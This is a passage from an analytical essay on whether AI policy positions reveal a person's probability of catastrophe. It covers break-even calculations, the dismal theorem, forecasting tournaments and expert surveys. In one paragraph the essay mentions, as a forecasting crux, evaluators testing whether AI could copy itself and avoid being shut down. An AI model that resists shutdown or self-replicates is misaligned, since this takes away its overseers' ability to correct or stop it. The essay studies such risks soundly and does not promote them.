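Supporters of early rules can also argue that some rules produce the warnings. California's law requires developers to report critical incidents, and a compulsory test before release may reveal a dangerous skill that nobody was looking for. People who want to wait need this information even more than people who want to act now, so a reporting duty appeals to both groups, although they disagree about heavier regulation. A legislature could also pass a law that takes effect only when specified signs appear, which would remove most of the delay. Suppose such a law would raise w from 50% to 70% for a legislator who puts the risk at 1% and plans to wait. For the $10 billion programme, whose expected benefit at that risk is also $10 billion, the improvement is worth $2 billion.

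## When a policy position does not reveal a probability

To work backward from someone's position on an AI policy to a probability, an observer has to make four assumptions:

- The person chooses policies by expected value, weighing each outcome by its probability.
- The observer knows the person's other inputs (r, L, C and S).
- The person has one definite probability of harm in mind.
- The position the person states is the one they hold.

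If all four assumptions hold for a voter, a vote for the legislators' $10 billion research programme implies that the voter puts p at 1% or more. Each assumption fails for some people, and for them the bound changes or disappears.

### Rights, consent and precaution

Many people judge a policy partly by whether it is fair or legitimate, so their position need not depend on expected value. It can be hard to tell whether a position rests on a probability judgment. In *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, a philosopher complains that when colleagues dismiss AI risk, it is usually unclear whether they think the risk is negligible or think society should ignore it even if it isn't.

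Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, object to restrictions on grounds of legitimacy. They argue that a liberal state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, especially when a few people bear most of the cost, as with limits on open models. An official who accepted this could privately put the risk at 10%, be unable to justify that figure to the developers who would lose out, and oppose the limits for that reason. (One could reply that leaving AI unrestricted also exposes people to a danger because of a belief they reasonably reject, namely that AI is safe enough.)

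Someone could support safety rules as a precaution without having any probability in mind. Marcus argues in *p(doom)* that being unable to estimate a danger doesn't excuse anyone from guarding against it, and gives synthetic biology as an example. But he doesn't think the probabilities are high enough to justify bombing data centres, so he too needs some idea of the risk when judging drastic measures.

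A policy position can also depend on how harm is distributed. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) recounts the work of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. He described a way of valuing harm in which disabling one person for a year is worse than disabling 365 people for a day each. Expected value, as the break-even formula uses it, treats the two as equal. A licence that cost 10,000 small developers $1 million each and gave every other American a $40 benefit would also be worthwhile by this measure, since the total benefit is about $13.6 billion and the total cost is $10 billion. Someone who thinks the developers deserve compensation could oppose the licence while agreeing with every figure.

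An analyst can include some of these concerns in the formula. If an official thinks that overriding people's objections is as bad as losing another $90 billion, a $10 billion policy breaks even at 10% instead of 1%. The higher figure reflects the official's moral values as much as a belief about AI.

Other people set a limit on risk that doesn't depend on benefits. Starr suggested a limit for nuclear power of about 1 death a year for every 10,000 people, roughly the risk people accept in ordinary life. Someone who applied that limit to AI would oppose a system with a 0.02% annual chance of killing everyone, however many diseases it might cure. Their opposition shows only that they put the risk above 0.01% a year. An observer who assumed they were weighing risks against benefits might infer a much higher figure.

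### Different inputs with the same result

Two people can have the same break-even probability for different reasons. Suppose Ana and Ben both support the $10 billion programme and put the risk at 1.5%.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Share of risk removed (r) | 10% | 2.5% |
| Loss (L) | $10 trillion | $80 trillion |
| Cost (C) | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Side harm (S) | None | $10 billion |
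| Break-even probability (p*) | 1% | 1% |
| p* if a study finds that r is 5% | 2% | 0.5% |

The study disappoints Ana, who should now vote against the programme, but encourages Ben. An observer who knew only that both had a p* of 1% would have expected them to react the same way.

An observer who doesn't know the inputs can still try every plausible combination. If r could be from 2% to 20% and L from $5 trillion to $20 trillion, with no side harm, the programme breaks even at a probability between 0.25% and 10%. A vote for it then implies that the voter's p is at least 0.25%. This is a much weaker bound than 1%, but it would still rule out a p of one in a million.

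The meaning of p can also vary. In the formula, p is the risk if the government doesn't adopt the policy, but people who state a "p(doom)" (their probability that AI will lead to extinction) usually include whatever precautions they expect. A reader makes a related point in a comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. If everyone were sure that we would deflect any dangerous asteroid, the chance of an impact would be close to zero, but deflection would still be necessary. Similarly, someone who thinks the risk from AI is 20% without a treaty, but expects a treaty that will remove 90% of that risk, would state a p(doom) of 2%. An observer who used the 2% as p might wrongly call their support for the treaty inconsistent.

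The reader thinks this problem is worse for AI than for climate change. Companies try to make their systems controllable in order to sell them, so nobody can say exactly what AI development without precautions would look like. For a specific policy, though, the baseline only has to describe what would happen without that policy, including ordinary product testing.

### Whether people have a definite probability

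Narayanan and Kapoor think estimates of existential risk from AI are little more than guesses. They describe three ways a forecaster might justify a probability to a sceptic, and argue that none works for this risk.

Forecasters can estimate probabilities from similar past events, known as a reference class. Car insurers use past accidents among similar drivers. Their estimates might vary by 20% depending on the data they choose, which is good enough for insurance. But nothing like extinction from AI has happened before. People have suggested comparisons with animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, but we can't learn from either whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

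Forecasters can also deduce a probability from a theory. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and understand how impacts become less frequent as their energy increases, so they can estimate how often impacts larger than any yet observed will occur. The risk from AI depends on technical progress and politics, for which there is no comparable model.

Finally, Narayanan and Kapoor show that a forecaster's record on ordinary questions is almost no evidence of skill with very small probabilities. Such records are therefore little help in deciding whose estimate of extinction risk to believe, and the estimates differ enormously. In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, the middle half of AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%. For specialist forecasters, the same range was almost zero to 1%.

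They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability, and another who does the same but never gives less than 1%. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two differ on only 1% of events. On those events their logarithmic scores differ by about 0.01, so the average difference over all events is about 0.0001. Luck affects scores much more, and its effect on the average shrinks only with the square root of the number of forecasts. It would take about 100 million forecasts to show which forecaster was better, or about a trillion using the Brier score. So someone who gives one-in-a-million dangers a 1% probability could still have an excellent record.

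Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replies that everyone makes claims about the future and that numbers make them clearer. Hickman works for the forecasting site Metaculus, where the estimated chance that Russia would invade Ukraine rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% in February 2022, shortly before the invasion. This is good evidence for forecasting in geopolitics, but Narayanan and Kapoor already accept that it works there.

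Hickman's better point is that Narayanan and Kapoor make forecasts too. They say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and Hickman asks by how much. Another commenter on their essay similarly objects that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary. In a note answering a similar objection, Narayanan and Kapoor say that the burden of proof is on people who want to restrict freedom. That is a claim about when restrictions are legitimate, so opponents who rely on it don't reveal how large they think the risk is.

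Numbers also make it possible to check whether beliefs are consistent. Hickman imagines someone who puts the risk at one in a million, gives a 1% chance to a hugely disruptive AI cyberattack, and says they would raise their risk estimate to one in a thousand if the attack happened. Their current estimate should already account for the 1% chance of the attack, so they could consistently raise it to at most one in 10,000. The mistake would be hard to notice if they had only said that the attack would make them "much more worried".

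Ezra Karger, an economist who studies forecasts of extinction, told 80,000 Hours (*Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*) that researchers should track these forecasts over time. He compares this to surveys of expected inflation, which have run since the 1960s. Unlike inflation forecasts, though, forecasts of extinction can never be scored against the outcome they predict.

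### Setting the threshold first

Aryeh Englander, a doctoral student whom Marcus quotes, suggests working out which probabilities would change a decision before trying to estimate the risk. The next step is to find a plausible range for the risk and do more research only if a threshold falls inside it. If a person's range is 2% to 30%, the $10 billion programme needs no further analysis, because it breaks even at 1%, below the whole range. A licence that breaks even at 10% does need more analysis, if the research costs less than a better decision is worth.

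This answers part of Narayanan and Kapoor's objection, since a person can be very unsure about p and still be confident that it is above or below p*. Accepting a 1% risk of catastrophe also would not by itself justify enormous spending or a halt to AI development, as they fear it would. That conclusion also needs assumptions about r, C and S, and Jones's corrected baseline supports no spending at a 1% risk.

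If the range of probabilities someone considers plausible includes p*, an expected-value decision depends on their average. Suppose someone thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1% or 10%. The average is about 3.4%, so they should vote for the programme, although two of their three possibilities are well below 1%. Their vote shows that their average is above p*, but they might still honestly say that the risk is probably tiny.

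Averages can also mislead if p and r are related. Suppose a person thinks it equally likely that making AI safe is very hard, so that the risk is 20% and research does nothing, or fairly easy, so that the risk is 0.2% and research halves it. They should vote against the programme, because research helps only when the risk is already low, and its true expected benefit is $5 billion, half of what it costs. Yet their average p is 10.1%, far above the break-even probability of 0.4% implied by their average r of 25%. People who think AI is dangerous because alignment is difficult may often be in roughly this position.

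Some people may have no stable probability estimate. A commenter on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* discusses how the public's answers differed by six orders of magnitude depending on whether researchers asked for odds or percentages. The commenter expects a smaller effect among experts. If changing the format can move a person's answer from 1% to one in 100 million, neither figure is much help in predicting how that person would vote.

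### Bargaining, coalitions and commercial interest

Even people with a definite p may support a policy they don't want. A campaigner who would be satisfied with a licence that breaks even at 2% might begin by demanding a ban that breaks even at 10%, expecting to compromise. An observer who took the demand literally would infer a p of at least 10%, when the campaigner's estimate might be 3%.

Coalitions cause a similar problem because they combine unrelated measures in one bill. Suppose a legislator estimates that a bill's AI testing rule would do $5 billion more harm than good, but that its other measures are worth $8 billion. The legislator should vote for the bill despite thinking the risk is too low to justify the rule.

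Companies may want a policy because it hurts their competitors. If a licence costs a large developer $50 million but keeps out rivals who would have taken $80 million of its profit, the company gains $30 million even if p is zero. A smaller company might oppose the same licence to protect its own profit, even if it thinks AI is very dangerous. Khlaaf and West argue that AI companies now help decide how much risk is acceptable, although they have a direct interest in selling the technology.

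Stated probabilities can be strategic too. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that claiming a high p(doom) has become a way to show commitment to the AI safety community. People who want to build AI quickly could likewise claim a low one to show commitment to their own group.

Choices that require a sacrifice are usually better evidence of what someone believes. A company that gives up revenue for a safety measure reveals more about its beliefs than one that endorses a rule for everyone, although it may also be trying to improve its reputation. The formula can test an argument even if the person making it is insincere. If a lobbyist says that a licence is worth its cost because AI might cause a disaster, anyone can calculate how likely the disaster would have to be for that to be true.

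### Losses without a limit

The method also fails if people treat the loss as unlimited. If we count everyone alive today, the legislators' programme already breaks even at a probability of 1 in 800,000. If we also count a million future generations of the same size, the figure falls to 1 in 800 billion, and a programme that cost a thousand times as much would break even at 1 in 800 million. We can then infer almost nothing about p from support for either programme. If L is infinite, any p above zero is enough to justify the policy. If the policy might also increase the risk, the side harm is infinite too, and the formula gives no answer.

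The economist Martin Weitzman showed that fairly ordinary assumptions can lead to this result. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, called it the "dismal theorem". Let consumption today be 1 and future consumption be e^Y, where Y is its uncertain growth. If γ is risk aversion, as in Jones's model, the value today of one more certain unit of future consumption is

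β × E[e^(−γY)]

where β is a discount factor and E means the average over all possible values of Y. Very negative values of Y are disasters, in which an extra unit of consumption is extremely valuable.

If Y follows a bell curve whose spread we know, the average is finite, because as disasters get larger, their probability falls faster than their importance rises. But we have to estimate the spread from limited evidence. Allowing for that uncertainty gives a distribution with "fat tails", in which the probability falls much more slowly. The importance still rises exponentially, so the average is infinite. Taken literally, the theorem implies that society should give up almost everything it has in order to protect itself against the worst case.

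More evidence about ordinary outcomes doesn't settle how likely extreme ones are. *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman 2011) compares two distributions for the eventual warming if carbon dioxide doubles. Both have a median of 3°C and give a 15% chance of at least 4.5°C. The fat-tailed one gives a 1.4% chance of 10°C or more, 20,000 times the thin-tailed one's 7 in 10 million.

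Weitzman didn't think society should spend everything. In the 2009 paper, he made the answer finite by assuming a minimum level of consumption, below which people die. If γ is 2, this minimum is 1 / (1 + λ) of present consumption, where λ is the value of a life measured in years of consumption. A λ of 100 puts the minimum at about 1%, where another unit of consumption matters about 10,000 times as much as it does today. With a λ of 1,000, another unit at the minimum matters about a million times as much. Weitzman thought the right λ for a whole civilisation was probably far above 100 but couldn't say how far, so the conclusion depends heavily on an unknown value.

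In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, Nordhaus (2010) replied that the theorem needs very strong assumptions, including that people would pay almost anything to avoid even the smallest chance of zero consumption. On that assumption, they would pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision were 1 in 10^20. Real societies accept tiny risks when removing them would be ruinously expensive. He also examined economic declines in 188 countries since 1950 and found the tail too thin to produce an infinite result unless γ was about 4 or more, which he thought unusually high.

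In *Testing the Dismal Theorem*, Anthoff and Tol later checked three widely used climate models and found that two did not support the theorem, while the third did for low discount rates. None of this evidence settles the question for AI, because we can learn little about the likelihood of extinction from past recessions and wars. Nordhaus himself listed "robotic enslavement" among the other possibilities that deserve attention.

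His most useful point for policy is that Weitzman's theorem contains no policies, so it doesn't address whether anything can prevent the worst outcomes (Parson made the same point about Posner's ratio). Even when L is enormous, people can choose between two policies that have no harmful side effects by dividing each one's cost by the share of risk it removes, because L is the same for both. But a reader can no longer infer much about p from their choice.

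### Several catastrophes at once

AI also isn't the only danger that governments could spend money to reduce. Martin and Pindyck (2015) show in *Averting Catastrophes* that when there are several large dangers, adopting every project that passes its own cost-benefit test can be a mistake.

In one of their examples, two catastrophes are certain to happen later unless society prevents them, and each would halve consumption. Preventing either one costs 35% of consumption, both now and later. With a γ of 2 and no discounting, welfare is −(1/consumption now + 1/consumption later), so a figure closer to zero is better.

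| Catastrophes prevented | Consumption now | Consumption later | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5.00 |
| One | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Both | 0.4225 | 0.4225 | −4.73 |

Preventing either of two catastrophes is worth 40% of consumption and costs 35%, so each project is worthwhile on its own. But society does best by preventing only one, because paying for the first project leaves people poorer and makes further sacrifices hurt more. They would then pay at most 33% of what they have left to prevent the other catastrophe, which is less than its cost.

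In the same example, suppose AI will cause one of the catastrophes with probability p, and the other is certain unless society prevents it. If society can't prevent the other, the break-even probability for preventing the AI catastrophe is about 81%. If society has already paid to prevent the other, preventing the AI catastrophe isn't worthwhile even when p is 100%. Someone could therefore oppose an AI policy because they want to prevent a pandemic instead, without thinking that AI is safe.

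This affects only policies that are large compared with the whole economy, or many smaller ones together. The legislators' $10 billion is about 0.03% of American GDP, so spending it would hardly change what the country can afford. The effect matters much more for Jones's published budget of 15.8% of GDP, or for a ban that forgoes a large increase in income. Martin and Pindyck also warn against dealing with the most serious danger first and then considering the rest. In another of their examples, with three catastrophes, preventing only the worst is better than preventing either of the others alone, but it is best to prevent those two and leave the worst.

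### Who decides what risk is acceptable

Someone has to choose the values that go into these calculations. Khlaaf and West argue that the acceptable level of risk is a political question, based on Starr's distinction between measuring a risk and deciding whether to accept it. Starr thought that technical experts in a democracy should only measure risks, and that experts with the power to decide which risks to accept were a sign of an autocratic society.

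Khlaaf and West say that American nuclear safety standards came from broad deliberation among elected representatives, regulators and experts, even during the Cold War. They think AI companies and safety organisations have taken over this role, using a supposed arms race with China and speculative existential risks to justify weaker standards for military AI. The criticism doesn't fit everyone who worries about existential risk, since MIRI wants a treaty far stricter than any existing AI law. But MIRI's view that a 10% risk is unacceptable is still a political judgment, however good its technical evidence for the 10%.

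A single break-even figure can hide political choices. An analyst who values each life at $10 million, ignores people abroad and counts only people now alive has made three of them before estimating anything about AI. A table showing the break-even figure under different choices leaves more of the decision to legislators. Two legislators can agree on every estimate and still choose different policies, because only one of them would accept a 1% risk in exchange for better medicine.

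### Policies that suit a range of probabilities

An alternative is to look for policies that work reasonably well whatever the risk turns out to be. Analysts at RAND developed a family of methods for this, called robust decision-making. They test each policy in many possible futures and look for those in which it does badly, instead of finding the best policy for one set of estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly favour policies that help even if the risk is negligible. One of their readers replied that the policies should also be good if the risk is high.

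The table shows the net benefit of four options at three levels of risk, for a $10 trillion disaster. The figures are illustrative, and the government can choose only one option.

| Option | 0.1% risk | 5% risk | 10% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Resilience measure (net cost $2 billion, removes 5%) | −$1.5 billion | $23 billion | $48 billion |
| Research programme (costs $10 billion, removes 10%) | −$9 billion | $40 billion | $90 billion |
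| Strict limits (cost $200 billion, remove 50%) | −$195 billion | $50 billion | $300 billion |

One common rule is to minimise the largest regret, where regret is the difference between an option's result and the best result available at that level of risk. If the risk is somewhere between 0.1% and 5%, this rule favours the research programme, whose largest regret is $10 billion, compared with $27 billion for the resilience measure, $50 billion for doing nothing and $195 billion for strict limits.

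If the range extends to 10%, strict limits have the smaller maximum regret. Theirs is still $195 billion, but the research programme's rises to $210 billion, because at a 10% risk it achieves $210 billion less than the limits would. The result therefore depended on whether people considered 10% plausible enough to include, even though nobody had to say how likely each level of risk was.

A different decision rule can also change the choice. A government that refused to risk losing more than $2 billion would choose the resilience measure or do nothing, whichever range it used. The method still requires estimates of r, L, C and S, and robust planners often vary these as well. Strict limits could also do badly at a 10% risk if they might push development to a careless rival. If a government chooses the research programme by the regret rule, an observer can therefore infer something about the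 highest risk it was willing to consider, but not which risk it thought most likely.

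## Whether stating the numbers clarifies disagreement

Stating the probabilities behind a dispute could help by bringing people's estimates closer together, showing them which input they disagree about, or changing which policies some of them support. Each can happen without the others. Suppose two legislators start at 2% and 20% and talk until they reach 5% and 10%. Their estimates are much closer, but both would have voted for the $10 billion research programme from the start, because it breaks even at 1%.

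### Attempts to narrow the gap

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which participants forecast dangers including AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Some were specialists in these subjects, and others were superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting contests. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group persuaded the other much, despite four months of discussion and incentives to share their best arguments.

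Karger and colleagues think this would be puzzling if people weighed evidence methodically, but less so if people look for confirmation of what they already believe, especially when no result will embarrass them soon. In support, they note that the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long term but not for the short term. That pattern also fits a sincere belief that the danger will arrive only with much stronger systems. But such a belief less easily explains why the same people overestimated how worried everyone else was.

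Some readers thought the two sides had not engaged enough with each other's arguments. The institute therefore ran an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree, in April and May 2023. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the results the next year in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The researchers recruited 11 sceptics, who in the tournament had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%, and 11 concerned participants, whom the researchers expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants argued on an online forum and in one-to-one video calls, where each had to summarise the other's views.

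| Chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Median before | Median after | Range before | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 4% to 65% | 2.4% to 55% |

By the end, each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining gap. The most worried sceptic still gave a lower figure than the least worried member of the other group.

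Even the small narrowing may not reflect agreement. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three gave policy responses as the reason. GPT-4 had just come out, and politicians and the public were taking the danger more seriously than these three had expected. One participant went from 21% to 18% after concluding that Europe and the United States would probably adopt useful regulation. Since p excludes the effect of the policy under discussion, this person's p for that regulation may not have changed.

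Small shifts like these seem to be common in adversarial collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had taken part in them whether anyone's beliefs had changed. About 34% said yes, 24% said no, and 41% said it was complicated.

### Finding where the disagreement lies

The 22 participants were more successful at working out what they disagreed about. The median probability that AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100 was 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned. If an existential catastrophe requires AI of this kind, dividing the final risk estimates by these figures gives the chance of catastrophe once such AI exists. This is roughly 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the concerned, though medians don't divide exactly. Nearly all of the disagreement was therefore about what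 happens after such AI arrives.

The concerned and sceptical groups differed over how long AI would take to far surpass humans in every relevant area, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The median concerned participant predicted that AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic predicted 2450. Their estimates of the risk from AI over the next thousand years were much closer. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a halving of the population or very low human well-being, and the median concerned participant gave 40%.

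Rosenberg and colleagues also collected about 250 possible cruxes that events would settle by 2030. The one they expected to bring the sides closest together was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid being shut down. The sceptics generally distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps, but a real demonstration would worry them. The concerned would be reassured if years of progress passed without one. Even so, Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or about 5%. AI's near-term economic effects and its progress in many skills mattered even less.

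Answering a question can change what someone should support even if it barely narrows the gap between the two sides. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate how informative the better questions were for individual participants with two hypothetical people, each with a crux that has a 20% chance of happening. A sceptic who puts the risk at 1% would move to 3.4% if the crux happened and to 0.4% if it did not. A concerned person at 25% would move to 6.2% if theirs happened and to 29.7% if it did not.

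If delaying superintelligence would remove a tenth of the risk, the crude calculation used for pauses implies that the sceptic should accept a delay of up to about seven weeks at 1%, but more than five months at 3.4%. The concerned person should accept more than three years at 25%, but only about ten months at 6.2%. Both therefore have good reason to care about the answer, although they would still disagree widely after learning it.

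A survey of economists found a similar pattern in a less extreme dispute. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) asked for forecasts under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, and for the probability of each scenario. Disagreement about growth within a given scenario accounted for about 16% of the variation in forecasts of economic growth in 2030, and disagreement about how likely the scenarios were accounted for only 0.3%. Most of the rest was each economist's own uncertainty. Cunningham had earlier concluded that people disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve. The survey may overstate the contrast with that conclusion, because two economists could both have answered for "rapid progress" while imagining systems of different ability.

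People can also locate a disagreement without numbers. *Why They Disagree*, a study of opposing views about AI risk on the Lex Fridman podcast, sorts the premises behind those views into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. In the formula, factual and causal disputes mostly concern p and r, while moral disputes mostly concern L and C. People still need numbers to tell whether a disagreement is large enough to change a vote.

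The table applies the two groups' final medians to four measures from earlier sections. It assumes that each measure removes a tenth of the risk and that an existential catastrophe kills all eight billion people.

| Measure | Break-even probability | Sceptics (0.12%) | Concerned (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion research programme | 1 in 800,000 | For | For |
| Anthropic's postponed training run, if it delays superintelligence by 2 to 3 days | 0.05% | For | For |
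| Six-week delay to superintelligence | 0.9% | Against | For |
| One-year delay to superintelligence | 7.5% | Against | For |

The groups' estimates differ by a factor of more than 150, but on these assumptions they should disagree only about the longer delays. One sceptic argued that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity warranted the same policy response as a 25% chance, because both were "too damn high". This argument holds for the research programme but not for a one-year delay.

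### How the forecasts compared with events

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants had underestimated progress in AI. On four questions about AI tests, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the outcomes that occurred, and the specialists had given 24.6%. The biggest surprise was in July 2025, when AI systems performed at gold-medal level on the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance, and the specialists 8.6%.

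These results are weak evidence about extinction, though they might seem to favour the people who worry most about AI. Across all the questions with known answers, superforecasters and specialists forecasting in their own fields were about equally accurate. Both groups had been too optimistic about some climate technologies, such as hydrogen made with renewable electricity. The institute also found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that forecasters' track records are a poor guide to extinction risk.

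The Forecasting Research Institute has tracked opinion since June 2025 through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel of more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. In the first wave, panelists rated AI's likely effect on society by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where level 7 is a technology of the decade and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. They answered the same question about nine months later. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the average rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. The difference between the groups shrank by about half, from 0.36 to 0.17.

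That is a proportionally much larger narrowing than two months of structured argument had produced. It suggests that events can reduce disagreement among forecasters when debate doesn't, although the panel rated AI's importance, not its danger, and the institute had not chosen its members for their disagreement. AI also continued to progress faster than forecast. In spring 2026, the median expert expected that by the end of the year AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed in May, METR had measured 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

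*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) describes the panel's next survey, which asked about the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progress by 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. An expert with these estimates should think a policy that breaks even at 5% is worthwhile only if progress is rapid. If the policy breaks even at 1% or 20%, the speed of progress doesn't affect their choice.

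The Forecasting Research Institute has also begun to ask about benefits, which are a large part of C when a policy delays AI. Its *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* mentions a possible ten-year rise in life expectancy. If AI gave the average person ten extra years instead of the 1,400 years Bostrom assumed, the acceptable risk in his go/no-go model would fall from 97% to 20%. A dispute about p may therefore matter less than one about these benefits, which few people have tried to estimate.

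### Risk estimates and support for policies

If probabilities guided policy choices, people with higher risk estimates should support more costly measures. Surveys provide surprisingly little evidence on whether they do.

In March 2026, researchers surveyed 89 people before and after a Harvard University event about Yudkowsky and Soares's book. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. The share who agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose only from 93% to 96%. Almost everyone already agreed, so support could hardly have risen further. The question also didn't mention any tradeoff, so someone who puts the risk at 1% could easily say yes. Asking about a one-year delay or a large tax would have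 been a better test.

The event mostly changed newcomers' minds. Among people who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs. Among self-described experts, 20% lowered their estimates and nobody raised theirs. Because a single evening changed most newcomers' estimates, politicians should be careful about treating such figures as settled public opinion.

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues measured both forecasts and support for specific policies, though the policies addressed AI's economic effects rather than catastrophe. The public's forecasts of economic growth and employment differed only modestly from the economists', but 57.1% of the public supported a government job guarantee, compared with 13.7% of economists. Economists also did not simply favour the policies they expected to achieve most. They thought the job guarantee would raise labour force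 participation the most of the six policies, yet supported it least. They expected more generous unemployment insurance to change neither growth nor participation, but 62.3% supported it. Cost, fairness and views about the role of government evidently mattered more than these forecasts.

Both surveys suggest that the link between forecasts and policy views can be weak, but neither measures it for catastrophic risk. Measuring it would require asking the same people for a risk estimate, an estimate of r and their view of a costly policy aimed at that risk. None of the studies described here tested whether people change their minds about an AI policy after seeing its break-even probability. There may be no such study, so the claim that break-even figures improve policy choices may be untested. An experiment could give one group the usual arguments about a bill and another group the same arguments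 with a break-even table, then compare how the groups vote and how well they can name the input they disagree about.

### What experts think policies would achieve

In two recent Delphi studies, experts answered questions about r, or something close to it, and could revise their answers from round to round.

In the larger study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts over three rounds how likely each of 24 kinds of AI risk was to cause catastrophic harm by 2030. The experts answered both for a world with no additional measures against AI risks and for one with "pragmatic mitigations". Without the mitigations, they gave 18 of the 24 risks a chance of at least 10%. With them, only five risks stayed above 10%, but all 24 stayed above 5%.

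These cut-offs put rough limits on r. For dangerous capabilities, such as skill at deception or weapons design, the average estimate was 21.5% without mitigations. It stayed above 10% with mitigations, so the experts expected them to remove less than about 53% of this risk. For reckless competition between developers, the average was 16.6% without mitigations and between 5% and 10% with them, which implies an r between about 40% and 70%.

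These figures are hard to use in the break-even formula for two reasons. The study defined pragmatic mitigations as cost-effective ones, which assumes what a break-even calculation is meant to determine. It also defined catastrophe very broadly, as either $100 billion of damage or a million deaths. If a life is valued at $10 million, a million deaths is a loss 100 times as large as $100 billion of damage. The legislators' programme breaks even at a 1% probability of the larger loss, but it breaks even on the smaller loss only if that loss is certain.

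Saeri and colleagues write that their figures "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies", and that 10% is not an objective threshold. Their public summary, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, says that most established frameworks for managing risk would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable and require action. But a 10% chance of losing $100 billion is an expected loss of $10 billion, which would not justify a measure that costs $20 billion even if it eliminated the risk.

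In the smaller study, by Romanosky and colleagues for RAND (see the section on public spending), 24 experts judged 11 categories of legal and policy measures meant to make a catastrophe less likely. They did so in three rounds in January and February 2025, and were not very optimistic about most of the categories. They rated incentives to find and disclose risks highest, along with voluntary safety standards. They rated mandatory audits, mandatory standards and government restrictions on particular actors lowest.

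By the last round, the experts had become more sceptical that most of the measures were feasible. This shows that discussion can shift opinion about policies, but not that the experts came to think less of what the measures would achieve. Someone can believe that mandatory audits would remove half the risk and still call them infeasible because Congress would never pass them. Suppose a campaign for an audit law costs $10 million and has a 2% chance of success, and the law would bring a net benefit of $1 billion. The campaign is worth $20 million on average, twice its cost, even though it will almost certainly fail. Legislators already voting on such a law should ignore the 2% and consider only the law's costs and benefits.

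### Forecasts conditional on a policy

One way to estimate r is to ask forecasters for two probabilities, the chance of catastrophe if a government adopts a policy and the chance if it doesn't. The difference between them may reflect only the circumstances in which governments adopt such policies, not the policy's effect.

Suppose there is a 25% chance that AI soon causes a frightening accident. After an accident, the risk of a later catastrophe would be 20% without a licensing law, and if there is no accident it would be 2%. The law halves the risk in either case. Congress has an 80% chance of passing it after an accident and a 10% chance otherwise. A forecaster who knows all this should answer as follows:

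| | If the law passes | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the accident has happened | 73% | 7% |
| Chance of catastrophe | 7.5% | 3.2% |

A reader who compared 7.5% with 3.2% would conclude that the law more than doubles the risk, when the law actually halves it. The law looks harmful because Congress tends to pass it when the situation is already dangerous. The law can also look more effective than it is if competent governments are both more likely to pass it and better at handling accidents.

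Forecasters expect policy to depend on events. Many respondents in Karger, Kuusela and colleagues' study thought rapid AI progress would make new policies more likely. Some members of the institute's panel expected early disasters to lead to protective rules before a catastrophe could kill a tenth of humanity.

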